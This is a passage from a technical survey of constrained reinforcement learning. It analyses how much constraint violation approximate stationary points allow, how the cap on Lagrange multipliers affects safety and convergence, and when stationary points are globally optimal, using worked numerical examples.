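In the one-state example with μ_max = 10, the pair θ = 0.7, μ = 1 has a policy residual of zero because the Lagrangian is flat in θ. The expected cost exceeds its limit by 0.2, so the multiplier residual is 0.2 and the sum of the squared residuals is 0.04. A bound on the policy residual alone would accept this pair, and even θ = 1, where the agent always takes the risk. Dai and colleagues' convergence theorem bounds only the policy residual. They acknowledge that a stationary point of the Lagrangian need not be feasible, and leave a convergence rate for the constraint violation to future work.

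### How much violation an ε-FOSP allows

Because ε bounds a sum of squares, ε = 0.0001 allows either residual to be as large as 0.01 if the other is zero. Nouiehed and colleagues' tolerance of 0.01 is therefore roughly the same requirement as Ying and colleagues' 0.0001. Ying and colleagues need on the order of ε⁻³·⁵ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In terms of the residual r = √ε, this is r⁻⁷, so making the residuals ten times smaller takes about ten million times as many samples.

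The table shows what a multiplier residual of 0.01 permits when μ_max = 10. Slack is the amount by which G exceeds zero.

| μ | Largest violation | Largest slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 9.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | No limit | 0.01 |

The definition allows unlimited slack at μ = 0, which is harmless because a policy well within its limit needs no multiplier. It likewise allows unlimited constraint violation at μ = μ_max, which has no counterpart in the KKT conditions.

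A point with a large violation and a multiplier at the cap is an ε-FOSP only if its policy residual is also small, and some problems have no such point. In the one-state example with μ_max = 10, any multiplier near the cap makes the slope of L strongly negative, which pushes θ towards zero. Every ε-FOSP with ε = 0.0001 has an expected cost of at most 0.51 and a multiplier within about 0.02 of 1.

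The two-step agent that must repeat its action with probability at least 0.82 has no such protection. At μ = 10 and p ≈ 0.495, the slopes of F and 10G cancel, so the policy residual is zero. The multiplier residual is also zero because μ is at its cap. The pair therefore meets the definition for every ε, although the agent repeats its action only half the time. Gradient ascent in p would move away from this point because it is a minimum of the Lagrangian.

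A theorem that Nouiehed and colleagues restate from earlier work leads to the same conclusion. If Θ and the range of μ are closed, bounded and convex, and L is twice continuously differentiable, then a pair with zero residuals exists. This holds even when no policy is feasible, in which case at least one multiplier must equal μ_max.

Zero residuals therefore don't always imply the KKT conditions. Dai and colleagues state without qualification that they do, as do Ying and colleagues in their main text. The lemma in Ying and colleagues' appendix adds the condition that μ must lie in the interior of its range. Taken literally, this requires every multiplier to be positive, so the lemma covers only points where every constraint holds with equality. The condition is stricter than necessary, because the proof also works for multipliers of zero, as long as all of them are below μ_max.

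With N agents, the Lagrangian averages over agents, so the gradient with respect to agent i's multiplier is Gᵢ/N, and the same residual allows larger violations. Dai and colleagues' simulated wireless network has 25 agents. With ε = 0.0001 and all multipliers well below the cap, one agent could miss its limit by 0.25 if the others met theirs, or all 25 could miss by 0.05 each.

*Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues) uses a different measure under the same name. It is the distance the multiplier moves after a full gradient step and projection back into the permitted range. For one constraint with G < 0, this distance is the smaller of |G| and μ_max − μ, instead of a product. At μ = 9.9, a tolerance of 0.01 permits a violation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the table. But once μ is within 0.01 of the cap, this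 measure too permits a violation of any size.

### Comparison with ε-KKT points

Much of the literature on nonconvex optimisation relaxes the KKT conditions one at a time. For one constraint and a tolerance r, a typical ε-KKT definition requires μ ≥ 0 and

policy residual ≤ r, G(θ) ≥ −r, and |μG(θ)| ≤ r.

The violation is at most r whatever the multiplier is. Some definitions are stricter. *On Penalty Methods for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization and First-Order Stochastic Approximation* (2023), which studies nested optimisation problems, bounds the gradient norms by ε but the constraint violation by ε². A gradient tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows a violation of at most 0.0001. *Stochastic First-order Methods for Convex and Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization* (2019) builds its definition on a point that satisfies the constraints exactly, and relaxes complementary slackness.

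The ε-KKT definition gives the stronger safety statement. If a pair satisfies the three conditions above with μ ≤ μ_max, its multiplier residual is at most r, because the residual is no larger than the violation when G < 0 and no larger than μG when G > 0. The pair is therefore an ε-FOSP with ε = 2r². The converse fails when μ is near μ_max, as in the two-step agent example.

Below the cap, the two definitions are close. If an algorithm returns an ε-FOSP with μ ≤ μ_max − 1, the violation is at most √ε, so a designer can bound the violation by checking the final multiplier. The product |μG| is at most √ε · max(1, μ), which is 0.05 for ε = 0.0001 and μ = 5. Separate tolerances for the two residuals, as in *Efficient Search of First-Order Nash Equilibria in Nonconvex-Concave Smooth Min-Max Problems* (2020), would allow a stricter tolerance on the constraint than on the return, but they wouldn't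 remove the problem at the cap.

Some methods also keep the constraints satisfied throughout the run. The 2019 paper replaces the nonconvex problem with a sequence of convex ones, and proves that if the first point strictly satisfies every constraint, so do all later points. *First-Order Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization* (2022) proves that the iterates of a method started from a feasible point stay feasible until it finds an ε-KKT point. By contrast, an ε-FOSP guarantee covers only the pair the algorithm finds, so the policies the agent tries during training may violate the constraint by more than the guarantee allows.

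## Why are the multipliers bounded, and what does the bound change?

An ε-FOSP can violate its constraint by a large amount only when its multiplier is close to the cap μ_max. Algorithms impose a cap anyway, because the Lagrangian becomes steeper, more sharply curved and harder to estimate as μ grows. Without a cap, the convergence proofs would not give a finite bound on the number of steps. A cap that is too low makes some unsafe policies stationary, and one that is too high slows learning. Some problems have unsafe stationary points however high the cap is.

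### What the convergence proofs need

The guarantee for gradient ascent on the return depends on the Lipschitz constant of the gradient and on how far the return can still rise. For the Lagrangian F + μG, both quantities can grow in proportion to 1 + μ, so the number of steps can grow by a factor of (1 + μ)² if F and G have the same Lipschitz constant and range. The earlier example with γ = 0.9 needed at most 200,000 steps to bring the gradient norm down to 0.1. With a multiplier fixed at 20, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 88 million steps.

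Sampling noise grows in a similar way. In the one-state example, the risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, so its net reward in the Lagrangian is 1 − μ. A single episode gives a slope estimate of (1 − μ)/θ with probability θ and 0 otherwise. Its variance is (1 − μ)²(1/θ − 1). At θ = 0.25, the variance is 3 for μ = 0 and 243 for μ = 10, so the agent needs 81 times as many episodes at μ = 10 to estimate the slope with the same error.

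Ying and colleagues show this dependence in their appendix. Their bounds on the gradient of the Lagrangian and on its Lipschitz constant in θ both contain the factor 1 + μ_max, and their bound on the squared sampling error contains (1 + μ_max)². Each agent in their network ignores the rewards of distant agents to reduce communication, and the resulting error in the gradient also contains the factor 1 + μ_max.

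The cap also limits the Lagrangian's total rise over a run. The ascent guarantee applies to the Lagrangian only if its values stay within a finite range, and μG is unbounded when μ has no upper limit.

### A bound from a strictly safe policy

When the Slater condition holds and the duality gap is zero, a short calculation gives an upper bound on the optimal multiplier. Let ξ be the slack of some strictly safe policy, so that G(safe) ≥ ξ > 0, and let μ* be the multiplier that solves the dual problem.

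1. With a zero duality gap, the best constrained return F* equals the maximum of F + μ*G over all policies.
2. This maximum is at least as large as the value at the strictly safe policy, F(safe) + μ*G(safe).
3. Since G(safe) is at least ξ, it follows that F* ≥ F(safe) + μ*ξ.

Rearranging gives

μ* ≤ (F* − F(safe))/ξ.

The multiplier is the weight on each unit of slack in the Lagrangian. If it were larger than this bound, the strictly safe policy would have a Lagrangian value above F*, which step 1 rules out. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei et al., 2020) states the bound for unrestricted policies in fixed-length episodes.

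With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, F* is at most 10 and F(safe) is at least 0, so a slack of 0.5 gives μ* ≤ 20. If the designer knows that the safe policy earns at least 6, the bound falls to 8. Without that knowledge, the bound rises to 200 if γ is 0.99, or to 1,000 if γ is 0.9 but the safest known policy has a slack of only 0.01. Tight safety limits can therefore require a very high cap on the multiplier.

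In the one-state example, the policy that never takes the risk has a slack of 0.5 and a return of 0. The best constrained return is 0.5, so the bound is 1, which equals the true multiplier. A designer who knew only that returns lie between 0 and 1 would get a bound of 2.

### Why the proof fails for restricted policies

The proof compares the optimal policy with a strictly safe policy that may be far from it. This works in step 1 because, with a zero duality gap, the optimal policy maximises F + μ*G over all policies. At a stationary point of a nonconvex problem, the KKT conditions rule out improvement only from small moves. A distant safe policy may then have a higher Lagrangian value, so its slack doesn't bound the multiplier.

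The cubic constraint from the previous section shows that the bound can fail completely, and it arises naturally when an agent shares one probability between decisions. Suppose the agent makes three decisions and takes the risky action with probability θ each time. It earns 1 if its first action is risky, so F(θ) = θ. It also receives a utility of 1/8 if the number of risky actions is even and −1/8 if the number is odd, and its expected utility must not be negative. The expected utility is

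G(θ) = (0.5 − θ)³,

so the best policy is θ = 0.5. The policy θ = 0 has a slack of 1/8 and a return of 0, which gives a bound of 0.5/(1/8) = 4. But, as the previous section showed, the optimum of this problem has no multiplier at all.

The dual problem has a solution, μ = 16/3, but it exceeds the bound of 4. At this multiplier the Lagrangian has two global maxima, θ = 0 and θ = 0.75, and neither is the constrained optimum. This difficulty arises because the decisions share one probability. With a full table, the agent could take the risk in the first two decisions and not in the third, which would earn 1 and leave a slack of 1/8, so the optimal multiplier would be zero.

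Ying and colleagues comment that the multiplier is bounded when the Slater condition holds and the utilities are concave in the occupancy measure. The lemma they cite also requires the set of achievable occupancy measures to be convex, apart from points on its edge. That condition generally fails for agents that randomise independently, as theirs do. For example, two agents that each choose A or B once can't produce AA half the time and BB the other half unless they coordinate.

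For general parametrised policies, Ying and colleagues assume that some first-order stationary point has all its multipliers strictly below μ_max. Dai and colleagues make the same assumption, except that they allow multipliers equal to μ_max, and describe it as standard practice in constrained optimisation. Both papers assume only that one such point exists, so an algorithm may still converge to a different point with a multiplier at μ_max.

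### The cap turns the constraint into a penalty

For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in μ, so its minimum over the range from 0 to μ_max is at one end. If G ≥ 0, the minimum is at μ = 0 and equals F. If G < 0, it is at μ = μ_max and equals F + μ_max G. The max-min problem with a cap is therefore the same as

maximise F(θ) − μ_max · max(0, −G(θ)).

The second term subtracts μ_max for each unit of violation and is zero for a feasible policy. This is called an exact penalty in optimisation theory because a large enough finite μ_max can give exactly the constrained optimum. A quadratic penalty can't do this when the constraint limits the return. In the one-state example, the objective with a quadratic penalty is θ − (c/2)(θ − 0.5)² for θ above 0.5, and its maximum is at θ = 0.5 + 1/c if c is at least 2. Even with c = 100, the agent takes the risk with probability 0.51. The exact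 penalty gives θ = 0.5 for any μ_max above 1.

A cap on the multiplier is also different from a fixed multiplier. Fixing the multiplier at μ gives the objective F + μG, which rewards the agent for slack, whereas a cap gives the exact penalty, which doesn't. With a fixed multiplier of 2, the agent in the one-state example never takes the risk, but with a cap of 2 it takes the risk half the time. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, note that a fixed weight is generally not guaranteed to reproduce the constrained solution, and that a large weight favours safety over return.

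The exact penalty gives a condition under which stationary points are feasible. Suppose there is one constraint, and that from every infeasible policy there is a permitted move of length at most 1 that, to first order, raises G by at least σ > 0 and lowers F by at most M. To first order, this move changes the Lagrangian by at least μσ − M. If μ_max is greater than M/σ, the move increases the Lagrangian when the multiplier is at its cap, so the policy residual can't be zero. If the multiplier is below its cap, an infeasible policy has a positive multiplier residual. Therefore, when μ_max is greater than M/σ, every pair with zero residuals is feasible.

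The same argument covers approximate stationary points. If both residuals are at most r, an infeasible policy must have a multiplier of at most (M + r)/σ. Setting μ_max at least 1 above this value keeps the violation at or below r. In the one-state example, reducing θ by 0.5 raises G by 0.5 and lowers F by 0.5, so M and σ are both 0.5. For r = 0.01, the multiplier is therefore at most 1.02, and a cap of 2.02 is high enough.

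This condition is much stronger than the Slater condition, which requires only one policy with slack. It also goes beyond MFCQ because it applies to every infeasible policy, including those far from the limit. It is no easier to check for a neural network.

### When the cap is too low

In the one-state example, the optimal multiplier is 1. The table shows which pairs have zero residuals under different caps.

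| μ_max | Pairs with zero residuals | Expected cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | θ = 1, μ = 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | Any θ from 0.5 to 1, μ = 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | θ = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0.5 |
| 40 | θ = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0.5 |

With a cap of 0.5, an extra unit of cost adds one unit of reward and at most half a unit of penalty. At θ = 1 the slope of the Lagrangian is 0.5, but θ can't increase, so the policy residual is zero. The constraint is violated by 0.5, which would normally push the multiplier up, but the multiplier is already at the cap, so its residual is zero too. This pair is therefore an ε-FOSP for every ε, even though the agent always takes the risk. It is also the global maximum of the penalised objective, so a better optimiser wouldn't help. Raising the cap to 2 makes the slope −1 at every infeasible policy with a multiplier at the cap, and only the correct answer remains.

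The row for μ_max = 1 shows why it matters whether a multiplier may equal the cap. The constrained optimum θ = 0.5 has a multiplier of 1, so the problem satisfies Dai and colleagues' assumption. But θ = 1 with μ = 1 also has zero residuals. Ying and colleagues rule out this cap by requiring the optimal multiplier to be strictly below it.

### Infeasible points that no cap removes

The strict inequality isn't always enough. The two-step agent that must repeat its action with probability at least 0.82 has a feasible stationary point at p = 1 with a multiplier of zero, so its problem satisfies both papers' assumptions for any positive cap. With the multiplier at the cap, however, the slope of the Lagrangian is

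3.6p − 1.6 + μ_max(4p − 2),

which is zero at p = (1.6 + 2μ_max)/(3.6 + 4μ_max). For μ_max = 10, this is the infeasible point from the previous section, p ≈ 0.495, where both residuals are zero and G ≈ −0.32. Raising the cap to 1,000 moves the point to p ≈ 0.49995, but the violation is still about 0.32. No finite cap removes the point, because the slope of G is zero at p = 0.5, where the constraint is far from satisfied. The penalty there is large but almost flat.

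Lemma F.6 in Ying and colleagues' appendix excludes this point by requiring the multipliers to lie in the interior of their range. The proof relies on raising the multiplier of a violated constraint, which is impossible if that multiplier is already at its upper bound. Their convergence theorems don't show that the pair the algorithm finds has multipliers in the interior.

This omission matters because of how the algorithm updates its multipliers. For a single constraint, it multiplies the current violation by a step size η_μ and sets μ to the result, limited to between 0 and μ_max. With exact values of G, the multiplier residual is then at most μ_max/η_μ at every iteration, whether or not the policy is nearly safe. For example, the two-step agent at p = 0.5 has a violation of 0.32. With η_μ = 100 and μ_max = 10, the update would set μ to 32, but the cap reduces it to 10, and the residual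 is zero. A small multiplier residual is therefore evidence of safety in this algorithm only if the multiplier is below the cap. In that case, the violation is exactly μ/η_μ, which is less than 0.1 with these settings.

Gradient ascent quickly leaves p ≈ 0.495, where the Lagrangian has a minimum. With the multiplier at 10, the Lagrangian's second derivative in p is 43.6, so each step with a step size of 0.01 increases the distance from this stationary point by about 44 per cent. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 reaches the feasible policies above p = 0.9 in 13 steps, while one that starts at p = 0.49 reaches those below p = 0.1 in 12.

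Other problems have infeasible points that attract gradient ascent. Suppose the two-step agent has to meet a different constraint: a utility of 1 for AA, 0.8 for BB and 0 for mixed sequences must average at least 0.9. Then

G(p) = p² + 0.8(1 − p)² − 0.9,

and only policies with p above about 0.948 are feasible. At p = 0, the agent misses the required level by 0.1, but G falls at a rate of 1.6 as p increases. For any return with a finite slope at p = 0, a high enough cap makes this policy a local maximum of the penalised objective. Raising the cap further only strengthens the pull towards it, so gradient ascent stays there with the multiplier at its cap.

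For the agent with the cubic constraint, the penalised objective has a local maximum at θ = 0.5 + 1/√(3μ_max), where the policy violates the constraint by (3μ_max)^(−3/2). A cap of 12 gives θ ≈ 0.667 and a violation of about 0.0046, while a cap of 48 gives θ ≈ 0.583 and a violation of about 0.0006. A higher cap reduces the violation, but no finite cap makes the policy at this maximum feasible.

If a multiplier is at its cap and the constraint is still violated, a designer can test whether the cap is too low by raising it and training again. If the violation disappears, the old cap was too low. If it stays about the same, training has probably reached a region where small changes to the policy can't fix the violation, and a different starting policy or a richer policy class is more likely to help.

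### How algorithms choose the cap

When the Slater bound applies, a common choice is twice its largest possible value. Ding and colleagues limit the multiplier to 2H/ξ for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how to train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a measure of harmlessness above a required level. They use the discounted version,

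μ_max = 2/((1 − γ)ξ),

which is 40 for γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.5. Their analysis covers policies stored as full tables, for which the duality gap is zero under the Slater condition. Real language models have far too many states for such a table, so the formula doesn't guarantee a sufficient cap for them.

Doubling the bound leaves a margin that helps to control violations. Suppose a policy violates the constraint by v, and its penalised objective is within δ of F*. With a zero duality gap, F(θ) − μ*v can't exceed F*. Combining this with F(θ) − μ_max v ≥ F* − δ gives

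v ≤ δ/(μ_max − μ*).

If μ* is at most 20, a cap of μ_max = 40 and an error of δ = 0.1 limit the violation to at most 0.005. If μ_max equals μ*, this argument does not bound the violation.

The formula requires ξ, so the designer needs a strictly safe policy or at least a reliable estimate of its slack. If the estimate is more than twice the true slack, the cap can fall below the optimal multiplier. For general parametrised policies, Ying and colleagues and Dai and colleagues assume that a suitable μ_max exists, but their assumptions include no formula for it.

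*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) formulates the problem without a cap on the multiplier. Its algorithm updates the policy quickly and raises the multiplier slowly until the policy satisfies the constraint. This avoids choosing μ_max, but the multiplier may never stop rising. If the two-step agent with the utility constraint is stuck at p = 0, it misses its limit by 0.1 at every update, and the multiplier keeps rising without changing the policy.

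### What happens when the cap is too high

A very high cap guards against a weak penalty but slows learning. If the policy's step size is inversely proportional to 1 + μ_max, as a direct extension of the ascent guarantee suggests, a cap of 40 makes the steps about 14 times smaller than a cap of 2 does. The agent takes these smaller steps even when its multiplier is zero and larger steps would be safe.

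Ying and colleagues' convergence bound also worsens as the cap, μ_max, rises. For one constraint, the squared multiplier residual is at most μ_max²/η_μ², and they set η_μ proportional to the cube root of the number of iterations. If the constant in η_μ stays the same, doubling the cap therefore means that eight times as many iterations are needed for the same bound. The actual residual may be much smaller, particularly if the multiplier never comes near the cap.

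Algorithms that accumulate violations can also take a long time to recover from a high multiplier. In Ding and colleagues' method, each update adds the current violation times a step size to the multiplier, or subtracts the slack times the step size if the policy has slack. The largest possible slack in the one-state example is 0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 the multiplier falls by at most 0.05 per update. If the multiplier climbs to 40 because the policy learns slowly, it takes at least 780 updates to return to 1, and until then the policy that optimises the Lagrangian never takes the risk. With a cap of 2, the return takes at least 20 updates. Ying and colleagues' algorithm doesn't have this delay because it recalculates the multiplier from the current violation each time.

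## When is a stationary point also globally optimal?

When a policy is a full table of action probabilities, a small first-order gain can guarantee a nearly optimal return, even though the return is nonconvex in the table's entries. The guarantee depends on how often the agent visits the states that matter to an optimal policy. It also holds for constrained problems, but generally fails when decisions share parameters or several agents randomise independently.

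### Gradient domination for a table

A function satisfies gradient domination if its distance from the optimum is at most a constant times some measure of stationarity. Agarwal and colleagues prove an inequality of this kind for tables. Suppose the designer wants a high return F from the starting distribution ρ but may train the agent from another distribution ν, with return F_ν. Every table π then satisfies

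F* − F(π) ≤ C · max ∇F_ν(π) · (π′ − π), over all tables π′.

The maximum is the first-order gain from earlier sections, without the limit on the length of a move. With S states, removing that limit multiplies the gain by at most √(2S), the greatest distance between two tables. The coverage factor C is the largest value of x*(s)/x_ν(s) over all states s, where x*(s) is the discounted number of visits to s by an optimal policy starting from ρ, and x_ν(s) is the number by the current policy starting from ν. If C is 10 and the maximum is 0.01, the return is within 0.1 of the best possible.

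The proof uses the advantage A(s, a), which is the amount the agent gains by taking action a once in state s and then going back to its current policy.

1. The performance difference lemma of Kakade and Langford writes the shortfall as a sum of advantages: F* − F(π) = Σₛ x*(s) Σₐ π*(a|s) A(s, a). To see why, follow the optimal policy π* and record at each step how much its action gains or loses relative to the current policy. These amounts add up to the whole difference in return.
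2. The average advantage in a state is at most the largest one, so the shortfall is at most Σₛ x*(s) maxₐ A(s, a). No term in this sum is negative.
3. Since x*(s) is at most C · x_ν(s), the shortfall is at most C · Σₛ x_ν(s) maxₐ A(s, a).
4. The slope of F_ν with respect to π(a|s) is x_ν(s)Q(s, a). The sum in step 3 is therefore exactly the first-order gain from moving towards the table that takes the best action in every state.

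The advantages don't depend on where an episode starts, so the two starting distributions affect only the weights on the states. Step 4 also relies on being able to change the table's action in each state separately.

### States the agent never visits

In the two-step example, AA pays 1, BB pays 0.8 and mixed sequences pay nothing. Let the agent now see its first action. Its table has a probability p of playing A at the start, q of playing A after A, and u of playing A after B, so

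F = pq + 0.8(1 − p)(1 − u).

At p = q = u = 0, the agent always plays B and gets a return of 0.8. Raising p or u lowers the return, and neither can go below zero. Raising q changes nothing, because the agent never reaches the state after A. The policy is therefore stationary, although p = q = 1 would give a return of 1. The inequality still holds, but C is infinite because the optimal policy visits a state that the current policy never visits. The worst policy in the five-state MDP, p = q = 0, was stationary for the same reason.

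If one training episode in ten instead starts in the state after A, as if the agent had just played A, the training return becomes 0.9F + 0.1q. Its slope in q is 0.1 at the policy that always plays B. The gain is 0.1 and C is 10, so the inequality bounds the shortfall by 1, while the true shortfall is 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent on p, q and u raises q by 0.01 per step. After 80 steps q reaches 0.8, the return from BB. From then on, raising p also improves the training return, and the agent moves towards always playing A.

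A designer can bound C before training. Starting in a state counts as a visit to it, so x_ν(s) is at least ν(s), and C is at most the largest value of x*(s)/ν(s). This bound is useful in a simulator that can start an episode in any state, but a physical robot may be unable to start safely in some states.

With poor coverage, a policy can be nearly stationary but far from optimal, even if it has a positive chance of visiting every state. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it moves right in 20 consecutive states, and a wrong move ends the episode. If it moves right with probability 1/4 in each state, the slope with respect to each of those probabilities is (1/4)¹⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹². This policy would pass almost any stopping test, although its return is about 10⁻¹² and the optimal return is 1. Starting each episode in one of the 20 states, chosen uniformly at random, reduces C to at most 20.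 Agarwal and colleagues use a similar chain to show that first-order methods can't avoid a dependence on coverage, even with exact gradients.

They also bound the number of iterations that several methods need to come within ε of the best return. In the table below, D is the coverage factor with visits scaled to sum to 1, and A is the number of actions. The last column uses S = 100, A = 4, D = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and omits unstated constants.

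| Method, with exact gradients | Order of iterations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the table, with projection | D²SA/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) | 4 × 10¹² |
| Softmax with a barrier against extreme probabilities | D²S²A²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Softmax with natural policy gradient | 2/((1 − γ)²ε) | 2,000 |

Ordinary gradient ascent on a table of softmax parameters provably converges to the optimum, but the proof gives no rate, because the gradient can almost vanish at bad policies that are nearly deterministic.

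Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. For a softmax table, each update multiplies π(a|s) by an exponential function of the advantage A(s, a) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The number of visits to s cancels out, so the policy changes just as fast in a rarely visited state as in a frequently visited one. That is why the last row doesn't contain D. But an agent that learns from samples must still estimate the advantages, which it can't do well in states it rarely visits.

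### From the return to the Lagrangian

For a fixed multiplier μ, the Lagrangian F + μG is the return of an ordinary MDP whose reward combines the original reward with μ times the constraint signal, plus a constant. Gradient domination therefore applies to it. If a table has a small first-order gain and good coverage, its Lagrangian value is within some small δ of the highest value that any policy achieves for that μ. The best constrained policy is one of the policies in this comparison, and its term μG isn't negative, so

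F(π) + μG(π) ≥ F* − δ.

This gives a global guarantee for an ε-FOSP. Let r = √ε, so that neither residual exceeds r. If the policy has slack, the bound on the multiplier residual gives μG ≤ r · max(1, μ), so the return is at least F* − δ − r · max(1, μ). With δ = 0.1, r = 0.01 and μ = 5, the return is at most 0.15 below F*. If the policy violates the constraint by v, its return is at least F* − δ + μv.

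In the previous section, some unsafe policies stayed stationary with the multiplier at its cap. This can't happen with a well-covered table if the duality gap is zero and μ_max is above the optimal multiplier μ*. The violation bound from that section also holds for any multiplier μ above μ*, with μ in place of μ_max, so the violation v is at most δ/(μ − μ*). This is zero at an exact stationary pair, where δ is zero.

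With a cost limit, the best policy depends on the starting distribution ρ, because all starting states share the same budget, whereas without constraints a single policy is optimal from every starting state. A designer can still compute the policy gradient from ν, but has to measure G from ρ.

### Why the duality gap is zero

The value of the dual problem is never below F*. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain and colleagues prove that the two are equal if rewards are bounded, the Slater condition holds, and the agent may use any policy that depends on the current state.

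They study how the best return changes with the limit. Let P(ξ) be the highest return among policies with G ≥ ξ, so that P(0) = F*. The function P is concave: given the best policies for two limits, the agent can average their occupancy measures and so obtain the average of both their returns and their slacks. A concave function lies below some straight line that touches it at ξ = 0, and the Slater condition ensures that this line isn't vertical. If its slope is −μ*, every policy satisfies

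F(π) ≤ P(G(π)) ≤ F* − μ*G(π).

Moving the last term to the left shows that no policy has a Lagrangian value above F* when the multiplier is μ*, so the gap is zero.

The earlier example, in which an agent earns 1 only if it takes a risk twice and incurs a cost of 0.5 each time, shows why this requires a full table. If the cost limit is 0.5 and the agent must use the same probability of taking the risk at both steps, P(ξ) is (0.5 − ξ)², which is convex. The best constrained return is then 0.25, but the dual value is 0.5, at μ = 1. With a full table, the agent can take the risk with probability 0.5 at the first step and then repeat that choice. Its expected cost is still 0.5, but its return rises to 0.5, which closes the duality gap.

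For parametrised policies, Paternain and colleagues assume that the class can imitate any policy closely. In every state, the absolute differences between the action probabilities must sum to at most ε. They then prove that the dual value for the restricted class lies between F* and

F* − (B₀ + ‖μ_ε‖₁B) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ bounds the reward, B bounds the constraint signals, and μ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter problem. The error is proportional to ε, but tight limits can make it large through the multiplier.

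This formula appears to lack a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when returns are ordinary discounted sums. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it slips, and every policy in its class slips with probability at least 0.0005 per step. The class then imitates a never-slipping policy to within ε = 0.001. For γ = 0.99 and a constraint that never binds, the formula allows a loss of at most 0.1, but the best return falls from 100 to about 95.3, a loss of about 4.7. With the extra factor, the formula allows a loss of up to 10.

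Paternain and colleagues test the theory on a grid where the shortest path to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99 per cent probability. They train a softmax table and find the best policy for each multiplier exactly, with a shortest-path algorithm. The measured duality gap is then effectively zero. If they merge neighbouring cells so that the agent must act the same way throughout each merged group, the gap grows, and with the coarsest merging the agent fails to learn a successful policy.

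### A zero gap can leave a hard maximisation

The dual problem has one variable per constraint, and its objective is convex in μ even when the return is nonconvex in θ. However, each evaluation of that objective requires the global maximum of the Lagrangian over policies, which is a full reinforcement learning problem. If the constraint never binds, the duality gap is zero with μ* = 0, however hard the return is to maximise. The NP-hard problem of the blind agent is an example.

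Paternain and colleagues deal with the difficulty by assuming that, for every multiplier, the learning algorithm finds a policy whose Lagrangian value is within δ of the maximum. Gradient descent on μ then reduces the gap between the dual value and F* to at most the sum of δ, a step-size term and a chosen tolerance, in a number of steps inversely proportional to that tolerance. For a tabular policy, gradient domination or the linear programme can justify the assumption. For a neural network, δ may be large, and nobody can measure it without knowing the global maximum. Paternain and colleagues add that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so they can't imitate every policy.

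Even maximising the Lagrangian exactly may not yield the right policy. In the one-state example, the Lagrangian is flat at μ* = 1, so an algorithm given the exact value of μ* could still return the policy that always takes the risk.

### Global rates for primal-dual methods

A primal-dual method raises the Lagrangian in θ and lowers it in μ. With natural policy gradient, such a method can work without fully solving the inner problem for each multiplier. Ding, Zhang and colleagues alternate one natural gradient step on the policy with one gradient step on the multiplier. Under the Slater condition, with a tabular softmax policy and exact gradients, the average shortfall in return and the average constraint violation over T iterations are both of order 1/√T, regardless of the number of states. Reaching an accuracy of 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 iterations, ignoring constants.

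The results also cover log-linear policies, whose softmax inputs are linear in given features, and more general smooth classes. For these classes, the guarantee includes an additional error that more iterations don't remove. Its size depends on how well the class can represent the policy improvements the method needs.

In *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (NeurIPS 2024), Mondal and Aggarwal reduce the number of samples needed by adding momentum to the natural gradient. They bring the shortfall and the constraint violation to order ε with about ε⁻² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. They assume that the scores are bounded and smooth, and that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite by a fixed margin. An ordinary softmax table violates the Fisher matrix condition. Their result also includes an approximation error that vanishes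 only if the policy class is rich enough.

By comparison, Ying and colleagues need about r⁻⁷ samples to guarantee a point that is only stationary, with a residual of r. Their setting is broader, so the two sample counts aren't directly comparable. Still, the structure of a CMDP can make it possible to guarantee a global optimum with fewer samples than a local guarantee needs.

These primal-dual guarantees concern averages over iterations, so slack in some iterations can offset constraint violations in others. In the one-state example, alternating between θ = 0 and θ = 1 gives the correct average return and cost, although neither policy is a good solution. An agent could store all its policies and draw one at random for each episode, but most users want a single policy to deploy.

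### Hidden convexity

The occupancy measure is an example of a more general structure. Fatkhullin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity*, study problems that become convex after a change of variables, even if the algorithm can't compute that change. In the notation of maximisation, they require a map c such that

- F(θ) and G(θ) are concave functions of c(θ),
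- the values of c(θ) form a convex set,
- and c has an inverse, with ‖c(θ) − c(θ′)‖ ≥ m‖θ − θ′‖ for some m > 0.

For a tabular policy, c maps the action probabilities to the occupancy measure. The last condition requires every change in the policy to noticeably change the occupancy measure, which amounts to a coverage condition. In the two-step example, changing q has no effect on the occupancy measure when p = 0, so the condition fails there, which is where the bad stationary point appeared.

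If the conditions hold and c is differentiable, every KKT point is a global optimum. By the chain rule, the gradient of the Lagrangian in θ is its gradient in the new variables multiplied by an invertible matrix. A policy therefore satisfies the KKT conditions in θ exactly when its occupancy measure satisfies them in the convex problem, where they guarantee optimality.

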